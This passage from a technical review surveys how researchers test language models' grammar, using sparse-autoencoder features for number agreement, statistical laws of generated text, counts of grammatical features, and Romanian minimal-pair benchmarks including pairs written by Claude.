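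The corpus limits which categories can appear. The labels from the 2018 news, for example, include ice hockey, cricket and characters from *Game of Thrones*. A more important limit for grammar is that Dalvi and colleagues removed articles, prepositions and auxiliaries before clustering, so any informative categories BERT may have for these words could not appear in the results.

The annotators' vocabulary matters too. Of the 174 labels, 152 are semantic and one, for words at the start of a sentence, is syntactic. The instructions told annotators to consider meaning first and syntax second, and many groups have more than one property, so the proportions are weak evidence of how much syntax the vectors contain. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation software, which can save effort by labelling groups automatically with traditional categories. Doing so would also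 encourage annotators to see the categories that the method was meant to do without.

### Why a category may have no effect

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Dalvi and colleagues tested whether their categories affect what a model predicts. Two groups of vectors can be easy to tell apart and still lead to the same predictions if the learned weights that multiply them cancel out the difference. The models they studied, ELMo and BERT, are also long out of date.

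Nalagatla and colleagues ranked dimensions by how well they detect a concept and by how much they increase the probability of its words. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Reversing the signs of the best detecting dimensions still made the concept's words less likely, but pushing them further in the expected direction had no effect. To make a model write about a concept, the researchers had to use the dimensions that most increased the probability of its words.

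### Sparse autoencoders

Recent searches for categories mostly use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The directions are called features:

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\epsilon(x)$$

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its strength in the vector x, b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce. Training makes ε small while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, and needs no labels. A researcher can also use the equation to test whether a feature affects the model's predictions, by changing its strength and putting the altered vector back into the model.

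Someone still has to find the grammatical features among thousands of others, and this often requires labels. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained supervised probes on Universal Dependencies labels in 23 languages and picked the features that most affected the probes. In Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B, up to half of the top features for a grammatical category were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Changing a single feature often changed the number, gender or tense of a translation. But the researchers also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model produced.

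### Plural as the marked number

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on the input-layer vectors of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They chose features by their effect on the model's verbs rather than on a probe. They supplied the contrast themselves, using sentence openings that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees".

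In Pythia, they first looked for features whose strengths barely overlapped between singular and plural openings, then narrowed the list using an estimate of each feature's effect. This shortcut missed important features in the two larger models, so they tested all 16,384 features in Gemma's input layer and all 32,768 in Llama's.

To measure an effect, they gave a feature on the plural noun the strength it has on the singular noun and left everything else alone. Let B be the model's overall preference for singular verb forms. The strength of the effect is the share of the gap between the two openings that this one change closes:

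$$\text{strength}=\frac{B(\text{plural, altered})-B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular})-B(\text{plural})}$$

If B is 2 for the singular opening and −2 for the plural, and the change raises the plural's B to 0.5, the strength is 2.5 / 4, or 0.63. They also did the reverse, giving the singular noun the plural's value. The table shows the strongest input-layer feature in each model. In each model's last row, the verb has to agree with "dog", and the change is made to that word.

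| Model | Opening | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | The man in the park | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | The man that the dog sees | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | The man that the dog | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | The man in the park | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | The man that the dog sees | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | The man that the dog | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | The man in the park | 0.33 | 0.67 |
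| | The man that the dog sees | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | The man that the dog | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find matching features for singular and plural. They found almost none for singular, only one in Llama's input layer and a few in Pythia on longer sentences. They conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default, as many linguists say of human languages. In Pythia, a plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing an output feature that otherwise favours singular verbs.

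The result is more credible because it went against the researchers' expectations, but the autoencoder may have contributed to it. An autoencoder that must use few features can use one fewer by having a feature only for the rarer value and representing the common value with the constant b. The difference between the two directions of change is weaker evidence because it was reversed in Llama.

Pythia's input layer also had several plural features rather than a single one. One responded most strongly to people ("farmers", "voters"), another to objects ("lamps", "trucks") and a third to words about art and religion ("poems", "saints"). These could be real subdivisions, but Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several.

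Forcing one feature to a high value just before the verb made plural verbs more likely. But in normal use, its value did not track whether the main subject was singular or plural in sentences like "The men that the dog sees". The model could respond to the feature but was not using it for this kind of agreement. Because a causal effect alone can mislead in this way, Solinsky and Pakhomov require both an effect when they change a feature and a clear difference in its normal values.

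Another feature may help to explain why language models sometimes choose a plural verb after "The boys that the mother", where "mother" needs a singular one. When the main subject is plural, the feature is active on every word of the clause that follows and favours plural verbs there too. Removing it made singular verbs more likely. Lakretz and colleagues had found that GPT-2 did worse than chance on the inner verb in similar sentences, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same in that model.

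The researchers' choice of verbs also matters. B covers 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token, and it gives less weight to verbs the model is unlikely to produce. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov treat such cases as noise, while Newman and colleagues would count them as evidence that the model can't conjugate every verb. The features Solinsky and Pakhomov found are therefore better at explaining the verbs Pythia is likely to use than its errors on the rest.

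The autoencoders reproduced the vectors of an untrained Pythia about as well as those of the trained one, so accurate reconstruction alone doesn't show that the model has learned grammar. In the vectors that control which earlier words the model attends to, removing a feature the autoencoders found disrupted agreement no more often than removing a random direction.

### The search for an error detector

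In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that respond to ungrammaticality in general. They used BLiMP pairs, divided into 13 phenomena, and six models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-9B. They set to zero the features that were most active on the unacceptable sentences relative to the acceptable ones.

If these features lower the probability of bad sentences, removing them should raise that probability more than removing random features does. Removing them should also barely change the probability of good sentences, and it should affect bad sentences more than good ones. The first prediction held for many phenomena. All three held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon in GPT-2 and for none in the other models.

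The third test is stricter than its description, however, because its formula compares the log probabilities of good and bad sentences after the features are removed, rather than how much they changed. A phenomenon passes only if the bad sentences end up more probable on average. Agreement between determiners and nouns in GPT-2 failed, even though removing the features raised the log probability of bad sentences by 0.185 and of good ones by 0.046.

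The negative result doesn't depend on this test alone. Even the first two predictions both held in the same layer for at most four of the 13 phenomena in any model, because the chosen features usually affected good sentences too. Hardy and Padó suggest that the relevant information may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoders merge it with other features. Either explanation would be compatible with the results of Li and Kim, who used probes to find a direction separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in many models. A direction can separate the two groups on average without matching any single feature or being specific to errors.

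## Comparing the statistics of generated and human text

Researchers can also evaluate a model without writing test sentences, by having it generate text and measuring whether that text has the statistical properties of human writing. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, recommend this partly because hand-built tasks take "large manual effort" and are prone to "implicit bias" about how grammar should appear.

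### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

Zipf's law relates a word's frequency f to its rank r in a list that starts with the most common word:

$$f(r)\propto r^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 1$$

If α is exactly 1 and the most common word in a book occurs 6,000 times, the second occurs 3,000 times, the third 2,000 times and the hundredth 60 times.

Heaps' law describes how the number of different words, v, grows with the length of the text, n:

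$$v(n)\propto n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Suppose β is 0.75 and the first 1,000 words of a text include 400 different ones. The first 10,000 words will then include about 2,250 different ones, and the first 100,000 about 12,650. New words keep appearing, but more and more slowly.

Zipf's law and Heaps' law are not independent tests. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) notes that many researchers regard Heaps' law as a direct consequence of Zipf's, though with some complications.

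### What shuffled text keeps and loses

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Evaluating Computational Language Models with Scaling Properties of Natural Language*, trained models on Wikipedia articles or *Wall Street Journal* news and generated a million words from each. They checked five properties of the text: Zipf's law, Heaps' law and three measures of long memory. They judged Zipf's law by eye and fitted the others by least squares on logarithmic scales. Long memory is the tendency of words or characters to come in clusters. For example, an article on cricket uses "wicket" many times, and the next article may not use it at all.

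The most reliable of the three was Taylor's law. The researchers cut a text into segments of equal length, counted each word in every segment, and calculated the word's mean count μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\sigma\propto\mu^{\zeta}$$

If every word is drawn independently of the others, ζ is 0.5, so the count of a word that is 100 times as common as another varies 10 times as much. For the Wikipedia articles, ζ is 0.62, so the count varies about 17 times as much.

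| Text | Heaps exponent β | Taylor exponent ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| The same articles with the words shuffled | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5-gram model | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Basic LSTM | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| LSTM with the best perplexity | 0.78 | 0.59 |

All these texts, including the shuffled one, also followed Zipf's law. Shuffling changes the order of words but not how often they occur, so "annoy Tim cats the" has the same word counts as "The cats annoy Tim". A text can therefore satisfy both laws without containing a grammatical sentence, or even real words. Wentian Li reported in 1992 that random text has Zipf-like word frequencies, and *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) returns to the subject.

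Failing a statistical comparison with human text is more informative than passing one. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii also looked at SeqGAN, a generator of a different design trained on image captions. Its output of about 118,000 words contained only 1,822 different words, while about 106,000 words of real captions contained 6,095. The model had evidently not learned to produce the rarer words.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii concluded that LSTMs and similar recurrent networks were the first models able to reproduce long memory. The Wikipedia results support this better than the news results do. The news training text had a Taylor exponent of 0.56, while most of the neural models scored between 0.50 and 0.53.

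Long memory is also a poor measure of grammar. One of the generators was a probabilistic grammar, which builds sentences from rules and probabilities extracted from the hand-annotated trees of the Penn Treebank. Its text had an exponent of 0.50, the same as shuffled words, because it generates each sentence independently of the one before. Any text made of perfectly grammatical but unrelated sentences would also lack long memory.

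The models in that study are now obsolete, but Tanaka-Ishii (2026) has since applied a related idea to newer ones in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*. She counted how often character sequences recur in long stories by four GPT models and in human-written books of matching length, with 100 texts in each group. The word "banana", for instance, contains five two-letter sequences but only three different ones, so two are repeats. From such counts she estimated how fast the variety of sequences grows as they get longer.

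Average growth in the human texts was about the same whether they had 35,000 characters or 594,000. It was clearly faster in text by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which she interprets as weaker reuse of earlier material. On an older measure, the length of the longest repeated sequence, GPT-5 was close to the human average. Whether GPT-5 writes like a person depends on which measure of repetition the researcher picks.

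### Comparing with a law or with human text

Meister and Cotterell questioned using laws as the standard. They trained two transformers, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a trigram model on English Wikipedia, and compared a million texts from each with a million held-out texts. Besides word frequency by rank and vocabulary growth, they measured the frequencies of particular words, document length, and the shares of symbols and of common function words such as "that".

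Their main measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the running totals of two distributions. If the 100 most common words make up 50% of one text and 45% of another, the gap at rank 100 is 0.05. The distance is the largest gap at any rank, so 0 means the distributions are identical. The table shows some of the results for word frequency by rank. In random sampling, the program draws each word according to the model's probabilities. Beam sampling extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones.

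| Text | Distance from a Zipf curve fitted to it | Distance from human text |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.148 | – |
| Transformer, random sampling | 0.150 | 0.004 |
| Trigram model, random sampling | 0.151 | 0.005 |
| Trigram model, beam sampling | 0.119 | 0.251 |

Human text doesn't follow the simple form of Zipf's law very closely. The trigram model's beam-sampled output came closest to it, but Meister and Cotterell judged that output the worst writing of all. They conclude that researchers should compare models directly with human text, which also avoids assuming a formula.

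Direct comparison shows that beam-sampled text differs from human text. But under random sampling, the trigram model came almost as close to human text as the transformer did, and it matched the frequencies of particular words better than any of the neural models, as we should expect of a model that works by counting words. Comparing directly with human text removes an assumption about the shape of the distribution, but these frequencies are still almost no evidence of whether the sentences are well formed.

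The models did worst on vocabulary growth, where every model moved further from human text as documents got longer. The transformers were closest, but they introduced too few new words in long documents, which Meister and Cotterell link to the repetitive babble others had noticed in such models. No combination of model and sampling method matched human text on every statistic.

### Sampling settings

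Generated text depends on both the model's probabilities and the method of choosing words. In Meister and Cotterell's experiment, the same LSTM's distance from human text in document length was 0.014 with random sampling and 0.516 with beam sampling.

The most familiar setting is temperature, T. The program divides the model's raw score u for each word by T before turning the scores into probabilities:

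$$P(w)=\frac{e^{u_w/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{u_{w'}/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature makes a model favour likely words more strongly. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts* (2018) reports that an LSTM trained on Dickens matched his Zipf exponent only at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9.

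Mikhaylovskiy (2025), in *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts*, repeated the comparison with 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mixtral families, counting tokens instead of words. The laws held only in a narrow range of temperatures. Most base models came closest to human text at a temperature near 1. At low temperatures, their texts soon degenerated and new tokens stopped appearing. The larger Llama models followed Zipf's law best at temperatures between 1.3 and 1.5 but came closest to human vocabulary growth at around 2.

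At higher temperatures, smaller models wrote gibberish that Mikhaylovskiy could not distinguish from natural text by its statistics. The shuffling problem therefore also occurs in text that a model generates.

### Counting grammatical features

Other researchers count grammatical features, which show more about how a model builds its sentences. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 English texts from six genres, including academic writing, fiction and transcribed speech. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, then compared the result with the author's next 500 words. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts still had output from all six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3.

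A program counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had assembled to describe how English varies between situations. These are some of the largest differences for GPT-4o:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | Leaning on his agility, Bryan dances around the ring. | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | That she left surprised us. | 2.6 times |
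| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | development, robustness | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | salt and pepper | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | The window was broken. | About half |

A classifier using only these features could usually tell human texts from model texts. It labeled 4.2% of the model texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as model-generated. In most of its other errors, it confused two sizes of the same model. Texts from larger models were not noticeably closer to human texts than those from smaller models.

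These results may depend on the models having had a sample of the author's style to copy. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a description of the situation, such as the topic of a conversation and who was taking part. They tested seven open models, including Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on five registers (varieties of language suited to a situation, such as news or conversation).

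Nieth and colleagues compared the whole distribution of 67 features, so a model could not do well by matching the averages alone. To estimate how much difference to expect by chance, they repeatedly compared two random samples of human texts. In every register, every model's text differed more from human text than those samples differed from each other. The models again used participial clauses and nominalisations too often, except in the Qwen models' stories. The model closest to human text varied with the register, so a single ranking would be misleading.

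Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that style shifts significantly between the first and second parts of human texts. A human baseline matters because comparing a model's continuation only with the opening of a text would attribute some of this normal shift to the model.

### Linguists' categories return

These studies don't need hand-written test sentences, but they do depend on earlier decisions about what counts as a participial clause or a nominalisation. Biber's list of features comes from a descriptive tradition that studies how often people use particular forms and which forms occur together. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories, and Biber grouped them with other features into a dimension of narrative style. Linguists defined and grouped these features decades ago, and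 programs now count them, so each new study takes little manual work.

The categories also depend on the language. Milička and colleagues used Biber's 67 features and six dimensions for English, but a scheme with 137 features and eight dimensions for Czech. If a model seems to write better English than Czech, part of the difference may come from the different feature schemes. Other researchers take their categories from a theory, as in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025).

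Word frequencies require few linguistic assumptions but reveal little about grammar. Feature counts reveal more because linguists have built grammatical distinctions into them, but they can miss whatever the feature list leaves out, as Nieth and colleagues acknowledge.

### Style and knowledge of grammar

Every feature in the GPT-4o table is grammatical. A model that uses five times as many participial clauses as people do has an unusual style, but it isn't making mistakes. The model also avoids the passive, but it might still recognise a malformed one.

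The distinction between what a model prefers and what it knows about grammar matters most for chat training. In the data from Reinhart and colleagues, the base versions of Llama 3 used most features at nearly human rates, while the instruction-tuned versions differed from human rates much more. Mikhaylovskiy found that instruction tuning also tends to raise the temperature at which text fits Zipf's law. Both results concern which words and structures a model prefers. Researchers would have to test the base and chat versions on the same minimal pairs to learn whether the training also changed the models' knowledge of grammar, and neither study did so.

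Generated text is the right evidence for questions about ordinary output, such as whether a model repeats itself or adapts its style to the genre. The model-weighted agreement score also concerns what a model tends to produce, but in sentences that a researcher has chosen. Generated text is much weaker evidence about rare structures, such as Marvin and Linzen's "The farmer that the parents love swims". If a model never writes a sentence like that, it may be unable to make the verb agree, or it may have had no reason to use the construction. A researcher can find out which only by giving the model such a sentence.

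## Romanian test pairs from linguists, treebanks and a language model

Romanian is a good language for comparing ways to get test sentences because linguists have written Romanian minimal pairs by hand, a program has made others from treebanks, and a language model has written thousands more. In *BLiMP-RO*, Radu-Stefan Popa and colleagues scored the same 19 models on all three sets. The four strongest models did worst on the hand-written pairs, while all ten small neural models that the team trained did worst on the treebank pairs.

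### From a treebank sentence to a minimal pair

The treebank pairs come from *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, by Jaap Jumelet and colleagues, which has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, including 2,056 pairs in Romanian. Every pair tests whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. A program builds the pairs from Universal Dependencies (UD) treebanks and from UniMorph, a set of tables listing word forms with their grammatical features.

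The program first searches the trees for a noun that is the subject of a verb. In "The boys walk", it finds "boys" and "walk". It skips sentences that annotators marked as containing typos or foreign words. It also skips subjects that contain a conjunction, because the joined nouns may differ in number or gender.

Next, the program checks whether the language requires agreement. In the Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that come before their verb have a plural verb. In Turkish, where plural marking on the verb is optional, only 16.1% do. The program drops the condition if a statistical test shows that the share is below 90%. If there are too few examples to decide, it keeps the pairs and marks them as uncertain. Turkish singular subjects have singular verbs 97.5% of the time, so the program keeps that condition.

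The program then looks up "walk" in the tables, finds the form that differs only in number, and produces "The boys walks". One sentence can give several pairs because "is" can become "are" or "am".

This process produced 1.4 million pairs, so the last step is to keep at most 100 for each condition, such as plural subjects that come before their verb. The program favours unusual sentences. It multiplies the frequencies of a pair's features, such as its verb form and the distance between subject and verb, and makes the chance of drawing the pair inversely proportional to the result:

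$$P(k)=\prod_i P(f_i),\qquad Q(k)=\frac{1/P(k)}{\sum_j 1/P(j)}$$

Here f_i are the features of pair k, and Q(k) is its chance of being drawn. Suppose the verb directly follows the subject in 80% of the candidates and comes later in 20%. All else being equal, each pair with a later verb is four times as likely to be drawn as one where the verb directly follows the subject. The drawn pairs are therefore more varied than ordinary text and contain more attractors.

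Nobody has to write or label new sentences, but the tests still depend on earlier manual work. Jumelet and colleagues point out that many annotators built UD and UniMorph over many years. The agreement check also replaces a linguist's judgment with the assumption that the grammar requires whatever writers nearly always do, so a correct form that people rarely use would look like an error.

The check can also pass pairs that don't test agreement. In one published Spanish example, "Ninguno de los dos escritores ha colaborado en los guiones" ("Neither of the two writers has collaborated on the scripts"), the program changes "colaborado" to the plural "colaborados". The result is ungrammatical because a participle after "ha" keeps the same form whatever the subject is. The pair probably passed because singular subjects nearly always occur with "colaborado", but so do plural subjects. Romanian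 forms its ordinary past tense in a similar way, though nobody has reported how many of the Romanian pairs have this problem.

Jumelet and colleagues spot-checked only some of the languages, because checking all 101 by hand would cost too much. They also acknowledge that the method works only for errors that consist of a wrong word form. For Romanian, they left out one treebank of nonstandard texts and one of a dialect, so the test covers mainly the standard language.

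### Earlier ways to use existing sentences

Researchers who write separate rules for one language can cover more of its grammar. *SLING* (2022), a Chinese test by Yixiao Song and colleagues, takes its sentences from a treebank of about 2.1 million words. A native-speaker linguist wrote rules that find a structure in the treebank and make it ungrammatical. The team wanted to avoid the artificial and sometimes nonsensical sentences of CLiMP, an earlier Chinese test built from templates.

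For *RuBLiMP*, Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) ran an automatic parser on Russian Wikipedia, news and books instead of using a treebank. Three of them wrote rules that add, replace, swap or move words to make 1,000 pairs for each of 45 paradigms, including negation and tense. Twenty linguistics students checked a sample and found 94.35% of those pairs to be sound. The rules had to be narrow because Russian word order is flexible and many altered sentences were still acceptable.

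A model may assign a real sentence a higher probability because the sentence was in its training data. To reduce this risk, Taktasheva and colleagues removed sentences in which even the least likely words had a suspiciously high probability in any of their 25 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, because the filter also favors sentences to which models assign low probability, and Jumelet and colleagues found that models do worse on these. The pipeline used by Jumelet and colleagues has no filter for memorized sentences.

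The Russian results also show how much the source of the sentences can matter. Accuracy on agreement differed by up to 35 points between RuBLiMP and CLAMS, an older test that native speakers translated from Marvin and Linzen's templates. The 40,100 acceptable Russian sentences in CLAMS use only 126 different tokens. Taktasheva and colleagues examined CLAMS by hand and judged that 15% of its Russian pairs did not isolate the phenomenon under test.

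*Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (Lau, Clark and Lappin, 2016) used round-trip translation, which needed neither rules nor trees. *Modelling the Effect of Context on Sentence Acceptability* (Lappin, 2019) describes the original sentences as coming from the British National Corpus and English Wikipedia. Researchers can't choose which errors translation introduces, so the method gives no score for a particular phenomenon. It also depends on poor translation, and a modern system would make far fewer grammatical errors.

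### Ten pairs by hand and 120 by Claude

Popa and colleagues adapted the phenomena in BLiMP and its Dutch counterpart, BLiMP-NL, to Romanian, using a reference grammar and their own knowledge. They wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena. In five experiments, 260 native speakers chose the more natural sentence in each pair they saw. Between 50 and 56 people judged each pair. Most participants were students, and the median age was 20.

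The participants saw 528 items. The team then removed 20 that were flawed or had no consistent right answer. The remaining 508 items contain 493 different pairs, because 15 pairs appeared in two experiments. In 20 of these items, both sentences are grammatical and the "right" one is just more natural. On the rest, people chose the intended sentence 96% of the time.

To get more pairs, the team gave a few examples to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and had it write 6,000 pairs for the same phenomena. Two or three annotators judged each pair, and the team kept the 5,942 on which they fully agreed. (Any two annotators agreed only 97.4% of the time, which implies more disputed pairs than the 58 the team dropped. Some disagreements may have been settled in another way.)

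Radboud University's BLiMP-NL divides the work in much the same way. It has ten hand-written pairs for each of its 84 paradigms, plus 90 more per paradigm that researchers generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. Neither project reports how many hours the writing took. The BLiMP-NL project page lists five members and a duration of 17 months, but that time also included collecting judgments from speakers.

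The hand-written Romanian items received 26,358 judgments, or about 52 each, while Claude's pairs received two or three each. In both projects, linguists analysed the grammar, chose the phenomena and wrote the examples. Claude saved them the work of inventing more sentences.

### Scores on the three sets

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model gave the intended sentence the higher SLOR, the score that corrects for length and word frequency. RoGPT2 and RoBERT are Romanian models with fewer than 125 million parameters. EuroLLM and Salamandra are multilingual models with 9 billion and 7 billion parameters. Popa and colleagues trained the others on captions from children's videos or on BabyBabelLM, a mixture of children's books, subtitles and speech to children. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

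| Model | Hand-written | Written by Claude | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERT | 92 | 95 | 98 |
| RoGPT2 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| EuroLLM | 82 | 91 | 96 |
| Salamandra | 82 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million caption words | 77 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-2, 10 million caption words | 73 | 72 | 68 |
| GPT-BERT, 1 million BabyBabelLM words | 71 | 71 | 66 |
| GPT-2, 1 million BabyBabelLM words | 65 | 68 | 64 |
| GPT-2, 1 million caption words | 65 | 62 | 59 |

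The treebank set covers only agreement, which makes up about 16% of the other two sets, so a comparison of their totals mixes differences in the grammar tested with differences in source. We therefore can't conclude from the totals alone that automatic methods produce pairs that are too easy for strong models and too hard for weak ones.

### Comparing agreement with agreement

Popa and colleagues also report scores by phenomenon for some of the models, combining the hand-written pairs with Claude's. Subject-verb agreement, the closest match to the treebank set, has 126 pairs, nearly all written by Claude.

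| Model | Claude's pairs, all phenomena | BLiMP-RO, subject-verb agreement | Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERT | 95 | 98.4 | 98 |
| RoGPT2 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million caption words | 74 | 72.9 | 71 |
| GPT-2, 10 million caption words | 72 | 65.9 | 68 |
| GPT-BERT, 1 million BabyBabelLM words | 71 | 53.8 | 66 |
| GPT-2, 1 million BabyBabelLM words | 68 | 51.1 | 64 |
| GPT-2, 1 million caption words | 62 | 50.8 | 59 |

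For the two Romanian models, the difference between the sources nearly disappears. A test of agreement alone raises their total because agreement is easier for them than the average phenomenon. It lowers the total for the small models because agreement is harder than average for them.

The small models tend to do better on the treebank pairs than on BLiMP-RO's agreement pairs, so treebank sentences don't seem inherently harder for them. Some of these gaps could be chance, since a score near 50% on 126 pairs has a margin of error of almost nine points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the BabyBabelLM models' gaps of 12 or 13 points. The treebank pairs may be easier because some of them test agreement in person, where Jumelet and colleagues found that models prefer the right form most strongly.

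There are no separate agreement scores for EuroLLM and Salamandra, so we can't check whether their higher treebank scores have the same explanation.

### Why Claude's pairs are easier for strong models

The hand-written pairs and Claude's cover the same 50 phenomena in similar proportions, so comparing their totals is much fairer. EuroLLM scored nine points higher on Claude's pairs, Salamandra eight, RoGPT2 four and RoBERT three. The larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. EuroLLM's score on the hand-written pairs has a 95% interval of 79.6% to 84.9%, well below its 91% on Claude's.

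The annotators' filter can't explain a gap of this size either, because it removed only 58 of the 6,000 pairs. Even if EuroLLM had got all 58 wrong, its score on the full set would have been about 90%.

The selection may have happened earlier, when Claude wrote the pairs. A linguist may deliberately include a difficult or unusual example, while a language model asked for 120 examples may mostly write typical ones. Models do better on less surprising sentences, and similar sentences are probably unsurprising to models trained on similar text. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* reports that in BLiMP-NL, pairs that speakers supported but a model-based filter flagged were 13.4 points harder for models than the pairs the filter accepted. A model that writes pairs may avoid the same kinds of sentence that the filter flagged.

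Vocabulary is a more likely explanation for the small models. Those trained on captions scored one to four points lower on Claude's pairs than on the hand-written pairs, while those trained on a million words of BabyBabelLM scored equally well or better on Claude's. The BabyBabelLM text contains 65.9% of the distinct words in BLiMP-RO, while a million words of captions contain 58.7%. Claude may have used more words that rarely occur in children's videos, but Popa and colleagues do not give separate vocabulary figures for the two sets of pairs.

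The scoring formula also affects the results, because raw log probability tends to favour shorter sentences. Romanian requires a second negative in "Nimeni nu a venit" ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not has come"), so leaving out "nu" makes the sentence wrong but also shorter. SLOR reduces the shorter sentence's advantage. The next table shows the effect on scores for the hand-written items.

| Model | Raw log probability | SLOR |
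|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 | 93.9 | 90.4 |
| GPT-2, 1 million caption words | 53.0 | 64.6 |

With raw probability, RoGPT2 does about as well on the hand-written items as on Claude's pairs with SLOR. The small GPT-2 drops almost to chance, below its 59% on the treebank pairs. Popa and colleagues give raw scores only for the hand-written items, so we don't know whether using raw probability would also change the scores in the other two columns. The treebank scores should change less, because both sentences in a treebank pair have the same number of words. Jumelet and colleagues used raw probability and an earlier release of EuroLLM, and got 97.7% on the Romanian pairs, close to the 96% here.

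So the small GPT-2's apparently higher score on hand-written pairs than on treebank pairs depends on both the mix of phenomena and the formula. It scored three points lower on Claude's pairs than on the hand-written ones, but that difference is within the margin of error.

### Conclusions that depend on the pairs

Popa and colleagues conclude that BabyBabelLM is consistently better training text than video captions. Models trained on a million words of each score almost the same on the hand-written items, with 65% for both GPT-2 models and 71% against 70% for GPT-BERT. BabyBabelLM's advantage is six points for GPT-2 and four for GPT-BERT on Claude's pairs, and five and four on the treebank pairs. The hand-written set is too small to rule out a modest advantage, but a researcher with only that set would have had little reason to prefer either text.

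The comparison between Romanian and multilingual models changes too. RoGPT2 scores eight points higher than EuroLLM on the hand-written pairs and three points higher on Claude's, but one point lower on the treebank pairs. Someone choosing a model for Romanian could reasonably pick either the small specialised RoGPT2 or the large multilingual EuroLLM, depending on which test they used.

Other conclusions hold whichever pairs researchers use. Popa and colleagues trained models on 15 amounts of caption text, from 100,000 to 8.2 million words. With each tenfold increase in text, GPT-2 gained 8.6 points on BLiMP-RO and 8.3 on the treebank pairs, and GPT-BERT gained 9.1 and 9.0. The 19 models also rank in almost the same order on the hand-written pairs as on Claude's.

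Comparing models on one set is therefore fair as long as the conclusion is limited to the grammar in that set. It is also reasonable to compare one model's scores on the hand-written pairs and on Claude's pairs, since both sets cover the same phenomena, but this can't separate the effect of who wrote the pairs from the effect of their vocabulary. Comparing either total with the treebank total shows little about how the source of the sentences affects scores.

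### What the treebank pairs leave out

Romanian marks some direct objects with the word "pe", as in "Îl văd pe Ion" ("I see Ion"). The sentence also shows clitic doubling, because "îl" ("him"), a short pronoun that attaches to the verb, refers to the same person as "Ion". Whether an object needs "pe" depends partly on whether it refers to a person and how specific it is. MultiBLiMP can't test this, because leaving out "pe" removes a word rather than changing a word's form. It also doesn't cover the double negative, the choice between subjunctive and infinitive, or the omission of subject pronouns.

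The table shows some of these phenomena. The figures for people cover only the hand-written items, while those for models also include Claude's pairs, so small differences between people and models mean little.

| Phenomenon | People | RoGPT2 | RoBERT | GPT-2, 1 million caption words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pe" and clitic with different types of noun | 92.5 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 66.8 |
| Object marking by animacy | 81.4 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 30.9 |
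| Clitic doubling | 95.1 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 68.4 |
| Double negatives | 97.9 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 49.1 |
| Clitics in negative commands | 97.6 | 66.4 | 60.7 | 47.0 |
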